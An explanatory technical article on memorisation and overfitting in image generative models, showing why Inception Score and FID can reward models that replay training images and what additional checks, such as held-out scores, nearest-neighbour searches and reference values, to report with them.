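# Memorisation and overfitting in generative models: what a single sample-quality score hides and which checks to report with it

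## Generators, sample-quality scores and memorisation defined

A generative model, today almost always a neural network, learns from a collection of examples and then produces new ones of the same kind, such as photographs or speech. Memorisation is the failure in which some of the model's outputs nearly duplicate examples it learned from. It raises questions of privacy and copyright, most obviously when the examples are medical scans or artists' work. It also makes models harder to compare, because researchers usually rank image models by a single number computed from the images they produce, and a model that copies can score very well.

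A generator is a trained model that turns each list of random numbers it is given into a new image (or other data). The images it learned from make up its training set. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph, sets out the usual assumption that these images are independent draws from some unknown distribution, such as all the photographs of dogs that people might take. Training adjusts the network to bring its own distribution as close as possible to that one. Researchers have only a finite sample from the unknown distribution, so a model can match the sample closely while missing the distribution.

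A held-out set consists of real images that come from the same source as the training set but are not used to train the generator. Many benchmarks include a validation set, for choosing between versions of a model, or a test set, for the final measurement, and both count as held-out sets. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. ImageNet, a larger standard benchmark, has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

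### Models that give a probability, and models that only give samples

Generators differ in what they provide besides images. An autoregressive model builds an image piece by piece and assigns each piece a probability based on the pieces before it. The product of these probabilities is the exact probability of the image. A normalising flow turns noise into an image through reversible steps, and running them backwards on an image gives its exact probability density (the counterpart of a probability for continuous values). A variational autoencoder, or VAE, learns to rebuild images from short codes and gives only a lower bound on the density. A diffusion model starts from noise, removes it in many small steps, and also gives a lower bound on the density. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images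 from real ones, and it provides only samples.

The usual check in machine learning is error on held-out data. This is simple for a classifier, because every held-out image has a correct label and one can count the mistakes. A generated picture of a dog has no correct answer to compare it with. For a model with a density, held-out likelihood is still a good substitute. It is the density the model assigns to held-out images, in practice reported as the average of its logarithm. If that average is well below the average on the training images, the model has overfitted.

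*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) starts from a simple case, the kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve of width σ on every training point. For example, with training points at 0 and 10, a held-out point at 3 and σ = 0.1, the average log density is 0.69 on the training points and about −449 at the held-out point. With σ = 3 the figures are −2.71 and −3.11. The narrow curves fit the training points better but give almost no density to points away from them, which the held-out point reveals.

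None of this applies to a GAN, because it has no density to evaluate. The training loss does not help either, because it scores the generator against a discriminator that is also changing. One of two workarounds researchers tried was the Parzen window estimate, which builds a density by putting bell curves on generated images, commonly 10,000 of them, and computes the held-out likelihood under that density. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that this estimate can rank a crude model above the true distribution. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, samples from the true distribution scored 243 nats (units of natural logarithm), while a model built by clustering the data scored 313.

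The other was to ask people. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, paid online workers to separate real CIFAR-10 images from generated ones. The workers were right 78.7% of the time and the researchers more than 95%. Results also changed sharply when workers got feedback on their mistakes. A measure that depends this much on who the judges are and how carefully they look is a poor basis for comparing papers. Bai, Raffel and Lin (2021), in *On Training Sample Memorization*, write that the automatic scores that followed arose because GANs were producing very realistic images but nobody could compute a likelihood for them.

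### The Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score (IS) in the same 2016 paper. It relies on Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which returns for any picture a list of 1,000 probabilities, one for each class. The formula is

$$\mathrm{IS}(G) = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

$G$ is the generator and $x \sim p_g$ is an image drawn from it. $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's list of probabilities for that image, and $p(y)$ is the average of those lists over all generated images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far $p(y \mid x)$ is from $p(y)$. It is the sum over classes of $p(y \mid x)\ln[p(y \mid x)/p(y)]$, which is zero when the two lists agree. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the divergence over generated images, and the exponential only makes the values easier to compare.

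The score rises when the classifier confidently recognises something in each image and when the images together cover many classes. With only two classes, cat and dog, if half the images get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half get the reverse, the average list is 0.5 and 0.5, every image has a divergence of 0.368, and IS is 1.44. If the classifier were completely confident about each image, IS would be 2. If it confidently labels every image a cat, each list equals the average list and IS drops to 1. IS is also 1 if every image is a blur to which the classifier gives equal probabilities of cat and dog.

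Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, prove that with 1,000 classes IS always lies between 1 and 1,000. The logarithm of IS equals $H(y) - H(y \mid x)$, where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. The first term is the entropy of the average list and is at most ln 1,000. The second is the average entropy of the individual lists and lies between 0 and the first term. The difference therefore lies between 0 and ln 1,000, so its exponential, IS, lies between 1 and 1,000.

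Researchers usually estimate IS by generating 50,000 images, dividing them into ten groups of 5,000, computing the formula within each group (taking $p(y)$ from that group alone) and reporting the mean and standard deviation of the ten results. Barratt and Sharma object that 5,000 images spread over 1,000 classes leave about five per class, too few for a good estimate of $p(y)$, and that the number of groups changes the score. A paper that reports IS should therefore give the number of images and the number of groups.

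### The Fréchet Inception Distance

No real image appears anywhere in the formula for IS. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, named this as its main drawback and introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to repair it. FID takes from the same kind of network an earlier layer rather than the final class probabilities. That layer assigns each image a list of 2,048 numbers, its features, and distances between images in this feature space roughly follow what the images contain. The method summarises the features of the real images by their mean $m_w$ and covariance matrix $C_w$, does the same for the generated images to get $m$ and $C$, and computes

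$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second measures how much the two sets of features differ in spread and shape, where Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and the score is zero only when the means and covariances match exactly. With a single feature, the formula becomes the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If real images have mean 5 and standard deviation 2 on that feature, and generated images have 5.5 and 1, FID is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, most of which comes from the generated images varying too little.

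FID uses only means and covariances, so it cannot detect any difference that leaves both unchanged. It did perform better than IS when Heusel and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to photographs of faces. FID rose steadily with the damage, while IS fluctuated, stayed flat or in some cases moved in the wrong direction.

Heusel and colleagues compared 50,000 generated samples with every image in the training set, which is still the usual practice. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, describe FID as the de facto metric for image generation and note that standard evaluation takes the real statistics from the training set. They explain that so many samples are needed because reliably estimating a 2,048 by 2,048 covariance matrix takes far more than 2,048 images.

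Papers usually rank their models by a single score, either IS, which uses no real images, or FID, which compares the generated images with the training images. Neither uses held-out images, which is why Barratt and Sharma warned that a model that reproduced its training data would score extremely well.

### Copying, overfitting, mode collapse and underfitting

Memorisation, or copying, means producing near-duplicates of particular training images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a diffusion model trained on only 8,192 CIFAR-10 images that was reproducing specific ones by the end of training. The extreme case is the replay model, a hypothetical generator that only returns images from the training set.

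Overfitting, a wider term than memorisation, means fitting the training set better than held-out data from the same source, with or without visible copies. For example, a training set might contain ten portraits from a population in which half the people wear glasses, but by chance eight of the ten sitters wear them. A generator that invents entirely new faces but puts glasses on 80% of them has overfitted. Counting only the glasses, its average log-likelihood is −0.50 on the training portraits and −0.92 on held-out ones, against −0.69 on both for a model with the correct proportion. A search for duplicates would find none. Theis and colleagues hold that most overfitted models do not reproduce their training images, even in slightly altered form.

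Copying can also occur without overfitting in the ordinary sense. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (van den Burg and Williams, 2021) treats overfitting as a global property, a gap between training and test performance that typically appears when training runs too long, and memorisation as a local one. A model may put all its probability in a region on the one or two unusual training images there, while generalising well elsewhere. Data can cause copying too, since an image that occurs many times in the training set will be generated more often. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates memorisation driven by overfitting from memorisation driven by the underlying distribution. A company logo that is identical wherever it occurs would be an example of the second kind, since even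 a perfect model should reproduce it.

Mode collapse means producing only a small part of the variety in the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) calls it a notorious behaviour of GANs. Meehan and colleagues give the example of data drawn equally from two bell curves. A model that captures only one of the curves, but does so perfectly, misses half the variety without copying any training data. The replay model has the opposite problem, since its output has all the variety of the training set but no new samples.

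A model underfits when it fits both the training set and held-out data poorly. The blurry images typical of VAEs are an example, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* explains their cause. When two different images share a code, the reconstruction that minimises squared error is their average. If a pixel is black (0) in one image and white (255) in the other, the model outputs grey (about 128), which matches neither. One model can have several of these failures at once. Meehan and colleagues found a VAE that copied its training digits in one region of the data and underfitted in another, so an average over all its samples could look good.

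### Novelty and fidelity

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) distinguishes novelty, which is whether a generator's samples differ from the training images, from fidelity, which is whether they look like the true data. A good generator needs both. A model that copies its training images has high fidelity but no novelty. Pure noise is perfectly novel but has no fidelity, and blurry samples from an underfitted model are also novel but not faithful.

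Papers differ on whether mode collapse reduces fidelity. Marion and Wu count accuracy of the whole distribution as part of fidelity, so a collapsed model loses fidelity even if each picture is excellent. Work on diversity uses the word more narrowly, for the realism of individual samples. *CADMA* (2026) follows that usage when it criticises FID for combining fidelity and diversity into one number, so that readers can't tell which of the two improved a model's score. Novelty is separate from both, since a set of copies of the training data can be realistic and varied without being novel.

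### The order of the checks

*Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) selected models using both FID and a measure of copying, because copying can make FID misleadingly low. It examined 50 generated images per model at each setting. That would catch wholesale copying, but if a model copied one image in a hundred, a sample of 50 would contain no copies about 60% of the time.

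A careful author does more, and starts before training, by setting aside a held-out set and removing from it anything that duplicates a training image. After training, the checks run in this order:

1. Compute a reference score, which is the headline score on real images instead of generated ones. Without it nobody can say whether an FID of 3 is good.
2. Compute the headline score against held-out images as well as training images. This is cheap, though Marion and Wu saw the two figures stay almost equal while a model went over to copying, so the absence of a gap clears nobody.
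3. Find the nearest training images to a batch of samples and look at the pairs.
4. Run a statistical test for copying, which replaces the impression from those pairs with a measurement over many samples.
5. Compute the held-out likelihood, if the model gives a density or a bound. For a GAN this step drops out.
6. Measure diversity. This comes last because the replay model is exactly as varied as its training set, and a high figure for diversity means little until the author has ruled out copying.

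## Why a model that copies its training images scores well

IS and FID each summarise a set of images by a few averages, and a model that only copies its training images matches those averages almost perfectly.

### Copying and the Inception Score

Written out as sums, the logarithm of IS is

$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = \sum_x p_g(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

where $y$ runs over the classes. The product $p_g(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ is the joint probability $p(x,y)$ of drawing image $x$ and then drawing label $y$ from its list. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $p_g(x)$ gives

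$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p_g(x)\,p(y)} = I(y;x)$$

$I(y;x)$ is the mutual information between label and image, the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about its label. Barratt and Sharma derive the identity in this way. To get the two entropies, go back to the first formula and split its logarithm into $\ln p(y\mid x) - \ln p(y)$:

$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)}_{H(y)} \;-\; \underbrace{\Big(-\sum_x p_g(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\ln p(y\mid x)\Big)}_{H(y\mid x)}$$

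$H(y)$ depends only on the classifier's class probabilities averaged over all generated images. $H(y\mid x)$ depends only on how evenly, on average, the classifier spreads its probability over the classes for each image. Neither involves comparing generated images with each other or with the training images. Two sets of images with the same $H(y)$ and $H(y\mid x)$ therefore get the same IS, however many distinct images they contain and whether those images are new or copied.

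Suppose a replay model has stored one photograph of a cat and one of a dog and returns each half the time. As in the earlier cat-and-dog example, the classifier gives each photograph 0.9 for its own class and 0.1 for the other. These average to 0.5 for each class, so $H(y)$ = ln 2 = 0.693. The entropy for each photograph is the same, so $H(y\mid x)$ = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325. The difference is 0.368, which gives an IS of $e^{0.368}$ = 1.445. A generator that kept producing new cats and dogs in equal numbers, classified with the same confidence, would also score 1.445.

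A model that stores *n* images can have an IS of at most *n*, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the choice of image, which is ln *n* for *n* equally likely images. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2020) shows that, with a perfect classifier, one image from each of *C* classes gives $H(y\mid x)$ = 0 and $H(y)$ = ln *C*, so the IS is exactly *C*. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 1,000 images are therefore enough to reach the maximum.

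Real classifiers are less certain, but the score can still approach the maximum of 1,000. Suppose the classifier gives each stored image's own class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the remaining 999 classes. Then $H(y\mid x)$ is 1.016 and IS is 362. At a confidence of 0.99 IS is 882, and at 0.999 it is 985. Real ImageNet photographs score only about 64, partly because the classifier gives uncertain predictions for many of them. A model that stored one confidently classified photograph per class, less than a tenth of one per cent of the training set, would therefore score far higher than the real photographs.

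Barratt and Sharma warned in 2018 about models that memorise "an appropriate subset" of their training data. Storing only the images that are easiest to classify gives a higher Inception Score (IS) than storing all of them. They asked anyone who reports IS to also report evidence that the model is not replaying its training data. They also reached an IS of 986 without storing any photographs, by starting from random pixels and changing them in 100 small steps that raised the classifier's confidence in each class in turn. They note that a model that replays its training data follows the same procedure, but starts from training images and takes no steps.

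IS can also reward a replay model for getting the mix of classes wrong. Thanh-Tung and Tran point out that a higher $H(y)$ means the average list of class probabilities is closer to uniform, not necessarily closer to the true mix. Suppose 80% of the real photographs are cats and 20% are dogs, and the classifier is always certain. The true distribution then scores 1.65, while a model that returns one stored cat photograph and one stored dog photograph equally often scores 2.

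### Copying and FID

Because FID normally takes its real statistics from the training set, it rewards copying even more directly. A replay model returns each training image with equal probability, so the mean and covariance of its features are simply those of the training set, $m_w$ and $C_w$. Putting them into both halves of the formula gives

$$\lVert m_w - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_w + C_w - 2(C_w C_w)^{1/2}\big) = \mathrm{Tr}(2C_w - 2C_w) = 0$$

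The measured FID of a model that copies its training images is slightly above zero because the evaluator draws a finite number of samples. In 50,000 random draws from 50,000 stored images, about 37% of the images never appear and many others appear more than once, so the sample's mean and covariance differ slightly from those of the full set.

A model may need to store very few images to get a low FID. In the earlier single-feature example, real images had mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and the generator's FID was 1.25. A model that stored just two images, with feature values of 3 and 7, would match both the mean and the standard deviation and have an FID of zero. More generally, *k* + 1 suitably placed points can match any mean and covariance of *k* features, so 2,049 points are enough for Inception's 2,048 features. A training set may not contain 2,049 images in the right places, but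 this indicates how little variety a model needs for a low FID.

A model that replays its training images still gets a low FID when the real statistics come from held-out images. The training and held-out sets are samples from the same source, so their means and covariances differ only by sampling error. That error is small for each feature, but it adds up over 2,048 means and about two million distinct covariance entries, so the FID is not zero.

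*Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) illustrates the problem with points drawn from a two-dimensional bell curve. It compares two sets of points standing in for generated samples, one almost on top of the training points and the other newly sampled from the same curve. The Fréchet distance to the training data was 0.11 for the copies and 0.10 for the new points. A statistic designed to detect copying, which is near zero when there is none, was −3.74 for the copies and −0.04 for the new points.

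### Replay against a trained GAN

Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, trained a GAN on CIFAR-10 and computed the usual scores for its samples. They then computed the same scores for the training set, as though a model had memorised it.

| Score on CIFAR-10 | GAN | Replay of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| IS (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
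| FID against training images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against test images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 5.63 |

Replay scored better than the GAN on every row. The GAN's two FIDs were identical, so overfitting by the GAN does not explain replay's better score against the test images. The GAN's scores are now out of date. *From Modes to Memories* (2026), for example, gives an FID of 3.90 for an ordinary diffusion model on CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the GAN's. The replay scores still hold because they depend only on the data and the scoring procedure. Better generators have narrowed the gap, but a replay model's FID against its own training images is still far below 3.90.

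Gulrajani and colleagues also asked how many training images a model would need to store to beat a GAN. They trained the GAN on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and expected it to produce something like 100,000 distinct images. They then scored increasingly large random subsets of the training images. Storing 32 images was enough to beat the GAN on IS, and storing 1,024 was enough on FID. A model that chose its images carefully might need fewer.

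*Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) tested trained generators rather than a simulated replay model. It measured how accurately each generator could rebuild particular images, which revealed memorisation in some of them. FID did not reveal it, whether the real images came from the training set or the test set. Bai and colleagues describe a Kaggle image-generation competition whose organisers added a penalty for copying to FID.

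### Copies mixed into real scans

A generator rarely copies everything, so it matters what happens when only some of its output is copied. Deo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage*, tested this on MRI scans, where a copied image may compromise a patient's privacy. They took 500 random slices from each of three public datasets (brain, knee and spine) and split each sample into training and test sets with no slices in common. They used the test set in place of a generator's output and replaced 5%, 15%, 30% and 45% of its slices with training slices.

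FID fell as the share of copies rose, which would normally count as an improvement. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets, also fell. FID falls because its formula includes the squared gap between the two sets' mean features. If a share *r* of the images are random copies, the gap shrinks to 1 − *r* of its original size, apart from sampling noise, so at 45% copies the squared gap is about 30% of what it was. The sets contained a few hundred slices at most, far too few for a reliable covariance matrix of 2,048 features, so the direction of the change is better evidence than any particular value.

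An earlier experiment by much the same group gave the same result. Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that Matter*, mixed copies into brain scans in the same four proportions, and FID, MMD and two related scores all appeared to improve. Repeating images from within the test set, which imitates a model that keeps producing the same picture, hardly changed the scores. To check practical usefulness, they also ran a network that outlines blood vessels on the scans and estimated the quality of the outlines, which was 0.907 with no copies and 0.909 with 45% copies. A copied scan is still a real scan, so usefulness for a task is not evidence of novelty either.

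### When copying makes FID worse

Copying does not always lower FID, but it does for the replay model because its stored images are numerous and representative. The effect is largest when the statistics for real images are computed from those same stored images.

Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, trained diffusion models of four sizes on between 10 and 100,000 ImageNet pictures. When the training set was small, nearly all the samples were copies of training images. As the training set grew, FID improved even while the models were still copying, because a larger set of stored images covers more of the data. Just after copying stopped, FID got worse and reached a local peak, because the samples were new but blurred. With still more data it improved again. Someone who chose between these models by FID alone could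 pick one that copies over one that has just begun to generalise.

Copying worsens FID when the copies all come from a narrow part of the data. *From Modes to Memories* describes a diffusion model whose CIFAR-10 training set contained heavily duplicated images. Of the model's 50,000 samples, 16,605 were copies, and its FID was 26.46, against 3.90 for the control model. Excluding those copies lowered it to 4.70. In the single-feature example, if a third of the samples all had the value 7 and the rest matched the real images, the mean would move from 5 to 5.67 and FID would rise from 0 to 0.46. FID detects this kind of copying only because the copies distort the overall mix of samples.

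The effect of copying on FID also depends on which real images the samples are compared with. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* follows a diffusion model trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Its FID fell until the model began to copy and then gradually rose, which the work attributes to lost variety. This rise would be expected if the real statistics came from the full dataset, since the model had stored only a third of it. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) compares 50,000 samples with the same 4,096 celebrity photographs that the model trained on. Copying can itself improve FID in this setup, so the work treats FID as a secondary measure.

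### A score that replay does not win

Gulrajani and colleagues wanted a score that a model could not do well on by memorising, and they showed that any such score must need a large sample to estimate. Suppose instead that *m* images from any generator are always enough to estimate a score to within an error ε. Let a second model store *m*² images from one generator and replay them at random. A sample of *m* images from the second model will often contain no repeats, and such a sample could just as well have come from the original generator. The estimate from that sample must be within ε of both models' true scores, so the two scores differ by less than 2ε.

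CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the square root of that is about 224. Any score that can be estimated from 224 images must therefore be almost the same for a replay model as for the true distribution. Only a score that needs a large sample can detect copying, but needing one does not guarantee detection. Evaluators usually compute FID from 50,000 images, yet a model that replays just 1,024 stored images still gets a better FID than the GAN.

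They also proposed a minimum standard, that a useful model should beat memorisation of the training set:

$$D(p, q) < D(p, \hat p_{\text{train}})$$

Here $D$ is a score where lower is better, $p$ is the true distribution, $q$ is the model and $\hat p_{\text{train}}$ is the training set treated as a model. In practice a held-out set stands in for $p$. Their GAN failed this test, with an FID of 38.6 against 5.63 for the training set. They argue that when storing the training set already gives a near-perfect FID on test images, it is unclear what a model gains by generalising. The standard applies only to problems that memorisation would not solve. For inferring the pose of an object in a picture, for instance, they say a model need not come closer to the true distribution than its training set does.

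To find a score under which a model could pass, they turned to neural network divergences. The evaluator trains a new network, the critic, to give high numbers to real held-out images and low numbers to generated ones. The score is the largest average difference that the critic achieves:

$$D_{\text{NN}}(p,q) = \sup_{f}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)]\Big)$$

Here $f$ ranges over the functions that the critic's architecture can represent, and sup means the largest value any of them can reach. The CNN divergence is a version that uses a small convolutional network (suited to images) and adds a penalty that stops its output from changing too sharply between similar images. Training uses 256 generated images at each of 100,000 steps, or about 25 million in all. A replay model with 50,000 stored images would show the critic each one about 500 times. The critic can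 learn to recognise these images and so separate them more easily from held-out images, which raises the score.

On CIFAR-10, the CNN divergence against test images was 12.9 for the GAN and 14.7 for the replayed training set, so the GAN scored better. Against the training images, replay scored almost zero, as it should when the two sets are the same. On small ImageNet pictures, replay needed more than a million stored images to beat the GAN on CNN divergence, compared with 1,024 on FID. With a critic that had a quarter as many channels per layer, it needed only 32,768, so how well the CNN divergence penalises memorisation depends heavily on the size of the critic.

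### Drawbacks of the trained critic

A critic resembles the discriminator that a GAN trains against, so the score may favour GANs. When Gulrajani and colleagues compared three kinds of model on CIFAR-10, where a lower score is better, the GAN scored 12.97, an autoregressive model 16.17 and a VAE 18.11. Memorising the training set scored 14.62, so only the GAN did better than memorisation, and they accept that this may reflect its similar training objective. They also reported the best of 64 GANs but the best of only ten runs for each of the other models, which gave the GAN a further advantage.

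A small held-out set also biases the score, because a critic large enough to memorise a replay model's images can memorise the test images too. With 10,000 test images, it sees each one about 2,500 times. To check whether this bias changes the ranking of models, Gulrajani and colleagues trained 64 GANs on 50,000 small ImageNet images and scored each against 10,000 held-out images and against 1.29 million. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated, which suggests that the bias has little effect on how GANs rank, but the experiment didn't test other kinds of model.

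Results are also comparable only if everyone uses the same code. Retraining the critic 50 times on one GAN changed the score by only about 0.5%, but a different architecture, software framework or even driver version could change it by more. Gulrajani and colleagues presented the CNN divergence as a testbed rather than a new standard.

Thanh-Tung and Tran showed that copied images can get a good score from a critic. They stored handwritten digits from MNIST and added fresh random noise each time they returned one. With strong noise, 1,000 stored digits scored much better than 60,000 clean ones, even though the pictures looked worse. The critic was never given exactly the same picture twice, so it could not learn to recognise the copies. Their remedy is to generate a fixed set of images once and train the critic on that set. More noise then made the score worse, as it should. For GANs that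 they had trained themselves, the two procedures gave similar results, which suggests that real GANs add little noise of this kind. However, a fixed set makes the critic less sensitive to variety, because that sensitivity came from training on a very large sample.

The trained critic's need for data also limits where it can be used. *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies small diffusion models trained on the output of larger ones, and rejects the trained critic for that purpose because it needs too much data.

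## Scoring real images to set a reference value

The first check is to compute the headline score on real images as a reference. Barratt and Sharma suggested this for IS, writing that a validation set's score is "in some sense" an upper bound on what a generator can achieve. For FID, where lower is better, the score of real images is similarly a lower bound. If new photographs from the same source have an FID of 1.7 against the training set, a generator with an FID of 3 still has room to improve, and one with 1.8 is about as good as can be measured with FID.

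Held-out images are a random sample from the distribution the generator is supposed to learn. A perfect generator would score the same on average, so the reference value is an expected score more than a limit. A model can beat it by overfitting, which means producing images closer to the training images than a new sample would be. It can also beat it by departing from the real distribution in a direction the score happens to favour, which turns out to be easy.

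### Noise between two sets of real images

Sampling error alone keeps the FID between two sets of real images above zero. In the earlier single-feature example, with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, the expected squared error in the mean of 100 real images is 4/100 = 0.04, and the error in the standard deviation adds about 0.02. The FID between 100 real images and the full distribution is therefore about 0.06, and for 1,000 images it is about 0.006. The total over Inception's 2,048 features can be large.

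Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, measured this noise on CIFAR-10. Two sets of 2,000 real images had an FID of 24.3, and two sets of 25,000 had an FID of 1.99. Using 12.5 times as many images made the FID 12.2 times smaller, much as the arithmetic predicts. With only 200 images in each set, the FID was 121.0 between real images and 130.8 for a diffusion model using 25 denoising steps. The model's score is fairly close to the real-image score, though it would suggest a broken model if reported alone. Chen's statistical test could still distinguish the generated images from the real ones.

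Comparing one pair of real samples gives a single value of the noise, and repeating the draw shows how much that value varies. Chalcroft (2026), in *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation*, made 20 draws from ChestMNIST, a benchmark of small chest X-rays with 22,433 test images. Each draw took two non-overlapping random sets of 10,000 test images. The FID between the two sets averaged 2.31, with a standard deviation of only 0.016.

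Chalcroft ranked models with a variant of FID that uses 192 features from an earlier layer of Inception. The floor, which is the score for real images, was 0.002 at 10,000 images, with 95% of 200 draws between 0.001 and 0.004. At 1,000 images the range was 0.008 to 0.039. The best model scored 0.07, which looks excellent beside ordinary FID values but is about 35 times the floor at 10,000 images. The ranges for real images cover only the noise in scoring. When Chalcroft retrained ten of the models with three different random seeds, the standard deviations of their scores ranged from 0.012 to 0.214.

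The floor also needs to be measured with the same set sizes as the models' scores, because the noise is roughly proportional to 1/*n* + 1/*m*, where *n* and *m* are the numbers of images on each side. Chalcroft compared 10,000 generated images with all 22,433 test images, but measured the floor between sets of 10,000. For standard FID, a floor measured at the models' set sizes would be about 1.7 rather than 2.31.

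### The procedure

1. Use the same scoring code for real and generated images, so that the network, the layer and the resizing are identical. Crop the real images as for training the generator.
2. Take as many held-out images as generated ones. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so an author who normally scores 50,000 samples should also score 10,000 of them.
3. Give the real images the same mix of classes as the generated ones.
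4. For FID, compare both sets with the same real statistics. For IS, shuffle the images and divide them into the same number of groups.
5. Score an equal number of randomly chosen training images in the same way.
6. Repeat the draws and report the average and the spread. If the held-out set is too small for many separate draws, split it at random into halves, many times over.

### How much the protocol changes the score

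Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with three versions of Inception. Inception v2 in TensorFlow gave an IS of 11.24, Inception v3 in PyTorch gave 9.74, and Inception v3 in Keras gave 10.85. The three networks have similar ImageNet accuracies, between 75.6% and 77.7%, yet the highest IS is 15% above the lowest. A GAN with an IS of 10.5 would score higher than the real images on the PyTorch network and lower on the other two.

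The CIFAR-10 reference value is weak in any case, because Inception learned ImageNet's classes. Its class probabilities for a single CIFAR-10 photograph have an average entropy of 4.66 bits, compared with 1.97 bits for an ImageNet validation image and 6.51 bits for an image of random pixels. Its most frequent labels for CIFAR-10 include "moving van", "threshing machine" and "milk can". A generator could score higher than the real photographs just by making pictures that look more like ImageNet's classes. Barratt and Sharma recommend IS only for ImageNet generators, unless the classifier is trained on the generator's own dataset.

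The number of groups has a smaller effect. IS was 9.91 with 50,000 images in a single group and 9.81 with 20 groups. Smaller groups give less even average class probabilities, which lowers the entropy $H(y)$ and the score. Barratt and Sharma propose averaging the class probabilities over all the images and reporting the average divergence without the exponential, so that the result does not depend on the grouping.

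Changing the class mix of a set of real images can raise its FID substantially. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, took 50,000 real ImageNet training images and changed only the class proportions. When 100 of the 1,000 classes supplied 10% of the images, their expected share, FID against the whole training set was 0.76. It rose to 1.32 when those classes supplied 20%, and to 2.73 at 30%. Keeping only 500 of the classes raised it to 7.80.

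### Two values for the ImageNet validation images

Barratt and Sharma also scored the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and got an IS of 63.0, 63.7 and 65.9 on their three networks. Yang and colleagues got 232.2 in 2026. The choice of network changed the CIFAR-10 score by 15%, so it is unlikely to account for a nearly fourfold gap. Group size accounts for little more, because with 5,000 images spread over 1,000 classes, chance unevenness lowers $H(y)$ by roughly 999/(2 × 5,000) = 0.1 and the score by about 10%.

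The entropy of 1.97 bits per validation image is a better clue. The average list can have an entropy of at most 9.97 bits, if it is even over all 1,000 classes. The difference is 8.00 bits, so IS can be at most about 255, just under $2^{8}$. The newer figure of 232.2 fits that limit well. For IS to be 63, the average list would need an entropy of only about 7.95 bits, as if the images were spread evenly over about 250 classes.

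Scoring the images in class order would produce roughly that, because each group of 5,000 would contain only 100 classes and the classifier would assign some probability to other classes. The variation between group scores also suggests this ordering, since it is larger than ten random groups of 5,000 photographs should show. The standard deviation was about 8, or 13% of the average, compared with 1% for CIFAR-10. Barratt and Sharma do not give the order, so this is an inference, but it means that 232 is a better reference for real ImageNet photographs than the commonly quoted 63 or 64. The earlier replay model with one confidently classified photograph per class would still score far higher, at 882.

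### Training images as a second reference

Vashist and colleagues scored random subsets of ImageNet's training images, which are what a replay model would produce, against the full training set. FID was 4.13 for 10,000 images, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. These scores are almost inversely proportional to the number of images (one third of 4.13 is 1.38 and one fifth is 0.83), so nearly all of the FID is sampling noise.

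Yang and colleagues' FID of 1.68 for the validation images also comes from comparing 50,000 images with the full training set. Both groups scored pMF-H, a generator that makes an image in a single step, so its results can be used to check whether their scoring agrees. Yang and colleagues scored it at 2.29 with 50,000 samples, and Vashist and colleagues scored it at 1.97 with 100,000. Doubling the sample should halve the noise and lower the FID by about 0.4. The actual drop was 0.32, so the two sets of figures look comparable.

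If so, about half of the validation images' score of 1.68 is noise. The other 0.8 or so reflects a real difference between the validation and training images, at least in Inception's feature space. A perfect copy of the training distribution would therefore score clearly better than new photographs.

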